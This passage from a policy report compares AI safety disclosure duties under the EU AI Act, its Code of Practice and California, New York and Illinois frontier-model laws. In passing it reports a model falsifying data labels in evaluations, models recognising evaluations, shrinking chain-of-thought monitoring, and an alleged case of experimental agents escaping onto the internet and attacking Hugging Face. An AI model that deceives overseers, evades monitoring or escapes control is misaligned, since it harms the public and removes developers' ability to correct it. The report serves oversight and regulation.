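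OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring in future models "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It doesn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model exceeds it. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle such a decision, since someone still has to choose how much risk is acceptable. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings that a test without failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

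### From test results to systemic risk

A test measures one ability or one safeguard. To assess systemic risk, a developer also has to judge how likely an attack is to succeed in the real world and how much damage it would do. OpenAI lists the cyber disasters it considered: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. The public card doesn't give a probability for any of them, before or after safeguards.

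The safeguards section of OpenAI's model card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report. The company's safety advisers and leadership used the full report when they decided the protections were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers, and it shared its biological scenarios only with selected outsiders. The public can read the conclusion and an outline of the argument, but European regulators are entitled to much fuller evidence.

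Anthropic publishes more of the argument, though in a separate document. The Opus 5.5 summary gives the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. That report sets out the case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, each of which it says makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they add much less if they rely on the same tests. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Because the claims are separate, a sceptical reader can find the step they doubt,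 unless the evidence for it is redacted.

### Would a standard form help?

Dhar and colleagues have also tried to fix the format. They reviewed 68 papers on how AI evaluations are reported and found three broad problems: reports often lack the details needed to repeat a test, results are hard to find and interpret, and there is too little evidence on risks, with no clear way for outsiders to challenge a claim and get an answer.

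Existing formats do not solve these problems because most describe something other than a model. FactSheets cover a complete AI service, Datasheets cover a dataset, and BenchmarkCards cover a test. The EvalCard would put one model's results in a single table, with the test, scoring method and prompting method beside each score. It has separate sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments, where the developer names the evaluator and links to the report. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to publish a procedure and timetable for answering challenges.

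They tried the form on a few models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, they had nothing to enter under safety tests or outside assessments. For an OLMo 2 model, they had one safety score, 80.6, with no metric given. These are small models, and the cards for Astra and Opus 5.5 contain far more. The form would still miss much of what matters in those cards, since its tables have no columns for the testers' time, their access or the safeguards running during the tests. Apollo's 0.17% would fit in the table, but Apollo's reasons for distrusting the figure would have to go in a footnote or the linked report.

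A line or two per test would cover most of the checklist without adding much to cards that developers can fairly say are long enough already. The card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A reader with limited time would find those extra lines more useful than another chart.

Their other objection is that some details would help attackers. OpenAI withholds the names of products in which Astra found flaws, because the makers may not have fixed those flaws yet. That is a good reason to omit a product's name or the wording of an attack. It hardly applies to the number of days a tester had, and attackers would learn little about how to succeed from the number of attempts. Retest results are harder to publish safely. Reporting that an old jailbreak still works would encourage attackers to try it, so a developer might have to fix the fault first.

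*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) collects public quotations from companies that are relevant to the Code's safety and security measures, and lists the measures with fewer than three. A quotation shows that a company has described a practice, but not how well the company carries it out. The paper also predates the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies that follow the Code now send the AI Office a confidential safety report on each model with systemic risk, which a search for public quotations would miss.

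## What must developers hand to European regulators in confidence?

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep a technical file that the AI Office can request, and it adds testing and reporting duties for models with systemic risk. The Act itself requires developers to send officials very little unless asked. Most of what developers send unprompted falls under the Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to give the AI Office a detailed safety report, called the Model Report, by the day they launch a model with systemic risk in the EU.

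### The technical file

The duty to keep the file comes from Article 53(1)(a). According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, developers must document a model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep the document current, and provide it "upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents. Its first section applies to all general-purpose models and covers:

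- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy;
- the release date, methods of distribution and licence;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to build the model into other systems;
- the design of the model and its training, including the main choices and the reasons for them;
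- the data, including its type, origin and quantity, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias;
- the computation and time that training took;
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Much of this is missing from the system cards of September 2026. For example, an official with the technical file can look up the amount of computation instead of estimating it. Wan and colleagues also found little public disclosure about how people use models and what effects they have, but the annex doesn't require data on either.

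The level of detail depends on the model's "size and risk profile", so a small company with a modest model can write a shorter file. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters, architecture and usage information public, don't have to keep the file unless the model has systemic risk. If a bank runs a small open model on its own machines, the model's developer may therefore not have had to write one.

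### What systemic risk adds

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

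The second section of Annex XI adds three entries to these developers' files:

- the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations;
- where applicable, the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, and any adaptation of the model, such as fine-tuning;
- where applicable, the system architecture, meaning how the software components fit together.

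These entries are less detailed than the previous section's checklist for judging an adversarial test. They don't cover how long the testers had, how many attacks they tried or which safeguards were running. The entry on adversarial testing requires a description of the "measures put in place" to conduct it, and a developer could write several pages about its red-teaming programme without giving those facts. An official who noticed the gap could ask for more, but the annex doesn't guarantee the AI Office a better account of the tests than the public can read in a good system card.

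### The Model Report

The Code of Practice is much more specific. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all general-purpose models. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

Before writing a Model Report, a company needs a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The Framework defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Signatories must approve the Framework at least two weeks before launching the model, and give the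 AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The Model Report then applies the Framework to a particular model. It starts with a high-level description of the model, including its training, the versions on the market and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. The justification must include safety margins, in case the developer tested the model too gently or attackers get around a safeguard. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold and describe how it made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators or governments.

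The conditions could be especially useful to the AI Office. OpenAI, for instance, has not published its limit on further loss of monitoring. If its case for releasing a model depends on monitoring, the Report should include the point at which monitoring becomes too weak to support that case. Measure 7.5, which covers developments that change the wider risk landscape, lists a less legible chain of thought as an example of what to report.

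### The evidence in the Report

Under Measure 7.3, the developer must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain the tasks, the scoring, and how it drew out the model's abilities. It must compare scores across versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full ability, and describe the access and other resources given to its own testers and any outside evaluators.

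These details would fill most of the gaps in the GPT-6 Astra card. For example, OpenAI would have to explain how it scored refusals, and a proper account of the testers' resources should include how many days they worked. The measure doesn't specifically mention the number of attempts or whether an old attack still worked after a fix, but the AI Office could reasonably argue that both belong in the Report, because the developer has to show that its safeguards are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking.

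The evidence only has to concern systemic risk, however. The Code names four such risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code mentions discrimination and economic security as examples to consider. But a Model Report is unlikely to cover a bank's question about whether a model misreads pay slips unless the developer sees a danger on a much larger scale.

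The Report might not contain a numerical probability of disaster either. Developers have to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but under the Code they can use a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical". The confidential Report might therefore be no more precise on this point than the public Astra card.

The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With these, officials can check whether a test measured what the developer thinks it measured, but five samples are far too few to reveal rare behaviour. Take Apollo Research's finding that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs. The chance that five random runs would include at least one such case is

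1 − 0.9983^5 ≈ 0.85%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing one, an official would need about 1,760 runs. The Code addresses this problem by requiring the developer to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to provide a "sufficiently large number" of random samples if the AI Office asks. The second requirement is the better check because the first depends on the developer recognising which runs matter.

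### Safeguards and future plans

The Report must cover all the safety measures on the model, how they meet the Code's requirements, and their limitations. One limitation the Code lists is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect.

The developer must state which attackers its security measures are meant to keep out and how. Those attackers must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. Under the Code, such an outside group is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the developer doesn't use one of the Code's listed protections, it must explain why its alternative works as well. This information would help a thief plan an attack, so the developer has good reason to send it only through a secure channel.

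Developers must also describe, at a high level, how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to develop it. They must say how future versions may differ in ability and behaviour, and which new safeguards they intend to add. Competitors would value this information, and it gives officials some time to prepare for new abilities. The Code treats such plans as subject to change, so developers are not bound to carry them out.

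Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A contract between a developer and an evaluator could therefore keep a report from the AI Office. The developer would still have to supply the results of relevant evaluations under Measure 7.3, but officials might not see the evaluator's interpretation. For example, if Apollo's warning that its low rates were weak evidence about Astra had appeared only in a confidential report, officials could have received the rates without the warning. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify that decision under the Code's exceptions.

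### When the Report arrives

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Report by the time they place the model on the EU market. Under Measure 7.7 they may redact only what national security law requires, so they cannot remove a passage simply because it contains a trade secret.

The developer may deliver the full Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still promptly send an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risk and any changes to the wider risk landscape. For a model released on 3 September 2026, as Astra was, the full Report would have been due by 24 September at the latest. During those three weeks, officials would have had the developer's conclusion and reasoning but not necessarily the test results behind them.

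A developer can submit the Report as late as launch day and still be on time. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply before releasing the model, so regulators may be using the Report to supervise a model that people already use.

The developer must update the Report when something materially undermines its case for accepting the risk. Measure 7.6 gives examples such as new tools that expand the model's abilities, a serious incident, or better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the developer is about to make such a change to the model, it must reassess the risk and finish the update before releasing the new version. After approving an update, the developer has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

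A developer must also update the Report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed model. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 came only eleven weeks apart, so the six-month rule may matter less than the rule on changes.

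Officials still depend heavily on the developer's own account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticize the EU's rules for this. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computation and test results. The Model Report makes verification easier by giving officials written claims to check.

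### What the public gets instead

Measure 10.2, which covers publication, has much weaker wording. Signatories publish a summary of the Framework and the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures.

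| Subject | Confidential Model Report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Why the risk is acceptable | Detailed justification, safety margins, and the conditions under which it would fail | High-level results of the risk assessment; no justification required |
| Safety evaluations | All relevant results, with the tasks, scoring and methods | Covered only by the high-level results |
| Sample inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Nothing required |
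| Safeguards and security | All measures, the limits of the safety measures, and reasons for departing from the Code's security list | High-level description, with removals |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available reports that confidentiality duties allow | Nothing required |
| Plans for the next six months | Development techniques, expected changes in the model, and new safeguards | Nothing required |

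Current system cards go well beyond this minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic publish individual test results and some findings from outside testers, none of which the measure specifically requires. A developer could replace a 200-page card with a short summary and still argue that it was following the Code.

The Code is better read as normally requiring developers to publish a summary for a new and more dangerous model, although they have wide discretion over the details. The measure separately exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one, and that exemption would have little purpose if developers could usually skip the summary anyway. However, the Code doesn't say who decides what is necessary, so the developer makes the first judgment. It might argue that it need not publish a summary because the AI Office already has the full Report and can assess the risk without the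 public's help.

### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Measure 9.3 of the Code turns this into deadlines. Except in exceptional circumstances, a signatory must send an initial report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
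- 10 days for a person's death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights protections.

The duty covers cases where the model contributed only indirectly, or where the developer only suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood". The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the event. Suppose a bank discovers on 1 October that an attacker has used its loan tool to steal client files, and tells the model's developer on 8 October. If the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the developer did not already know about it, the initial report is due by 13 October. The Code therefore requires developers to tell business customers and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

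The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. Analysis of the root cause can follow. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days after that. The Code does not require the developer to publish any of these reports. A bank that uses the same model might therefore learn of another customer's incident only if the developer, the customer or an authority disclosed it.

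### Which records the AI Office has to request

The Code's signatories send some records automatically and keep others until the AI Office asks.

| Record | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework and its updates | Within 5 business days of approval |
| Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim version |
| Updates to the Model Report | Within 5 business days of approval |
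| Initial report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days |
| Technical file under Annex XI | On request |
| Detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of how the model fits into AI systems | On request |
| Larger sets of random test samples | On request |
| Records of risk management processes and key decisions | On request |

Officials therefore have to request the most detailed technical records. A Model Report needs only a high-level description of the model's architecture, for example, while Measure 10.1 requires a detailed one in the documents that the developer keeps. Developers must retain these documents for at least ten years after the model's launch. They don't have to keep records of their processes and decisions in one place, and may compile them when the AI Office asks.

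This arrangement means a small regulator doesn't have to store and protect all the developers' secrets, but officials have to know what to ask for. If a Model Report gives a plausible summary of a weak test, they might never request the detailed record that would expose the weakness. The required samples and the description of the testers' resources give officials some chance of noticing it.

### How the law protects the documents

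Articles 53 and 55 refer to the confidentiality rules in the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, and the Code applies the same rules to documents that signatories send voluntarily. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security interests. The rules have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They therefore also covered documents that developers sent in the year before the AI Office could enforce developers' duties.

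Article 78 also limits officials to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must store the data securely and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Under the Code, the developer keeps its own detailed documentation for ten years. If a question about an old model arises years later, the developer may hold the only complete set of records.

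National authorities and the Commission may still exchange confidential material, but must consult the national authority that supplied it before disclosing it. The Commission and member states may also share it with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The confidentiality rules do not prevent authorities from issuing warnings, and duties to provide information under criminal law still apply. None of these exceptions gives a developer's customers a right to see the file, so a bank cannot use Article 78 to request the Model Report. It can obtain some information under the separate rules for downstream providers, set out in Annex XII and the Code's Model Documentation Form.

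### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must send Model Reports but has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

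*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign the Code. Alibaba, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs and Midjourney, which Wan and colleagues also scored in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, are not on the list of signatories either, though their absence alone doesn't prove that they refused. Signing also reveals little about how much a company publishes, since both IBM, which had the highest score in the index, and Mistral, which was in the lowest group, signed the whole Code.

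The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs the Code. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Neither article defines the phrase. Meta, which has not signed, doesn't have to write a Model Report, supply five samples per test or follow the Code's timetable for incidents, but it must keep the technical file. For any model with systemic risk, it must also run adversarial tests and report serious incidents without undue delay.

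In practice, the Code may serve as the standard even for developers that haven't signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects developers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. If he is right, a company that hasn't signed will need evidence similar to a Model Report, but won't know in advance what format and level of detail officials will accept.

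That assurance is the main attraction of signing. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), officials promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the official text by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has met its legal duties. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, creates a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not even requested one for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

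### Changes in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, mainly postponed rules for high-risk AI systems and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. It also rewrote the paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The new version removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the Union, which could have extended the code to companies that had not signed it. It requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish its view.

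The Commission was still offering the July 2025 text of the Code in September 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. So far the work has focused on applying the existing text. Signatories discuss it in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, and the CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) records a 17 July meeting on the safety and copyright chapters.

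The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how to interpret Commitment 8, the part of the Code on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It concentrates on four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Companies have to describe in their Frameworks how they allocate these roles. The report includes a detailed checklist for these descriptions, which officials and signatories can both use to judge whether a description is complete.

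## What do American laws make public, and what do they keep confidential?

American state laws rely more on publication than the EU AI Act does. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on every new frontier model. State officials receive much less confidential information than the AI Office does. They mainly receive short risk summaries and reports of serious incidents. Only California's law was in force in early December 2026, and Congress had not passed a federal equivalent.

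### Who California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as "much narrower", with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. With the 10 trillion tokens of training text in the earlier example, a model would need

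10^26 / (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12

parameters, or about 1.7 trillion, to reach the Californian threshold.

A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on large developers, and only they can face the law's civil penalties.

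Outsiders may be unable to tell which models SB 53 covers, as with the EU's threshold, because the law doesn't require developers to publish how much computation they used. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

The law also has a narrow subject, "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A loan tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants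 would not meet this definition.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous;
- the safeguards that apply at those thresholds;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the protection of unreleased model weights;
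- the risks from models that the company uses internally.

Under SB 53, the company sets the thresholds and decides which safeguards are good enough. It can change these choices, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The second public document is the transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise:

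- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took under its framework.

A system card that contains the information SB 53 requires counts as a transparency report, so for covered models, a document that was voluntary can now meet a legal requirement. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that exaggerated its safeguards in a card could therefore face a penalty.

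The required summaries can be very short. SB 53 doesn't require them to include the evaluators' names, their findings, or how much time and access they had. OpenAI's brief account of its unnamed jailbreak testers in the Astra card would probably satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators for that part of the testing. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. SB 53 also doesn't require anything on training data, but a separate California law, which the legislature's summary of the bill mentions, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about it.

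SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because it counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation.

### How redactions work

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

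Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is public in redacted form, but the following example is invented because no real marked passage was available to quote. If an outside tester got past a model's biology safeguards, the developer might remove the method from its report and write in its place, "Two sentences removed. They describe a working jailbreak, and publishing them would endanger public safety." The first sentence and the opening of the second give the character of the redaction, and the rest gives the justification. A reader learns that a jailbreak existed without learning how to use it. A note reading only "Removed for safety" would be far less useful, and to defend it the developer would have to argue that any further description would itself be dangerous.

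Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact. The law has no procedure for a customer or journalist to challenge a redaction, and the developer doesn't have to send the unredacted text to the state. The Attorney General could investigate and try to obtain it, but the developer has to keep it for only five years, while signatories of the EU's Code must keep their detailed documentation for ten.

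Many omissions also fall outside the marking rule. The law asks only for summaries of risk assessments, so leaving out the number of attacks that testers tried does not count as a redaction. A card with no marked redactions may therefore reveal less than a longer one with several. The rule also applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it might not cover a risk report that the company publishes voluntarily.

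### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made this information public. According to the Legislature's analysis, late amendments made it confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

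All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
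- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

This list is shorter than the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which covers any theft of a model's weights. California's first category makes such a theft reportable only if someone is hurt.

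The state's public records law does not apply to the risk summaries or the incident reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. A bank could not use that report to find out whether its supplier had reported an incident. However, the state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

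Officials may also hear from a developer's own staff. A frontier developer can't use a contract to stop employees who work on the risk of critical incidents from telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of SB 53. These employees may know what the developer has redacted, but their reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle behind SB 53 as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check the claims. The paper argues that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The statute gives officials summaries and brief incident reports but no routine access to the underlying tests, which supports this concern. An earlier draft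 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including the thresholds for computation and revenue, the contents of the transparency report and the rules on redaction. The main differences are in timing, penalties and audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
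|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the framework's ten subjects. California's law does not include that phrase. Developers in New York report to a new office in the Department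 of Financial Services and must submit internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts, but the law doesn't specify any facts about the model that it must include. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

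New York's law could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature, because the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks or supply more information after an incident. A separate bill from May 2026 would add outside verification of compliance, but the bill-tracking site Smith Moses lists it as still in committee.

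Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, called its annual audit requirement the first in the country. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the company disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in 2027, a year before the framework and the audits. The Act gives no later date for incident reports or basic transparency reports, so those duties appear to start in 2027 too.

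The audit comes closest to checking what developers withhold. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and restrict note-taking and copying.

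The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. Because that section allows only necessary redactions, an auditor could find that a developer had removed a passage without good reason. Neither California nor New York provides a routine outside check of this kind. But the audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass with a weak framework that it followed.

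Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state automatically gets only the redacted copy, and the Act entitles officials who ask for the report to a version "with redactions". But the Act also exempts from public access any unredacted audit report that officials hold, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. The auditor may still be the only outsider who normally sees the full text.

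PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (8 December 2026) reports that California lawmakers want to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

### California and the EU compared

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public by default | Safety framework and transparency report | Summary of training content; Code signatories also publish a safety summary where necessary |
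| What the regulator receives unasked | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of critical incidents | Reports of serious incidents; from Code signatories, also the full framework and the Model Report |
| Who decides on removals | The developer, which must describe and justify each one | The developer, for the public summary; signatories can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it |
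| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law is stronger for the public than the EU's arrangements because it requires large developers to publish something about risk for every new frontier model, even if officials already have the information. The EU's arrangements are much stronger for regulators, at least for companies that signed the Code, since California's officials mostly see the same documents as the public.

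The maximum penalties also differ greatly. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum would be €300 million. California's penalty depends on how serious the violation is and is capped at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove several hundred violations to reach a similar sum.

### Complaints that developers' public statements fell short

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's own framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour, such as deception and sabotage, in models with high cybersecurity risk. The new model had reached that level, but the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented them.

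OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had written in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The group replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

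The dispute is over whether OpenAI clarified its framework or changed it. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI may have complied. If it materially changed the commitment, SB 53 required the company to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. The watchdog could make its case only because both documents were public. Under the law, the Attorney General alone can sue for the penalty.

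In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over safety claims about models it had not released. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) dates the San Francisco filing to 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

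The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes prohibit. The court has yet to decide the case, but it exposes a limit of SB 53's public reports, since OpenAI would not have owed a transparency report on an experimental model it hadn't deployed. And when a cyberattack of this kind hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

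### Federal attempts to override state laws

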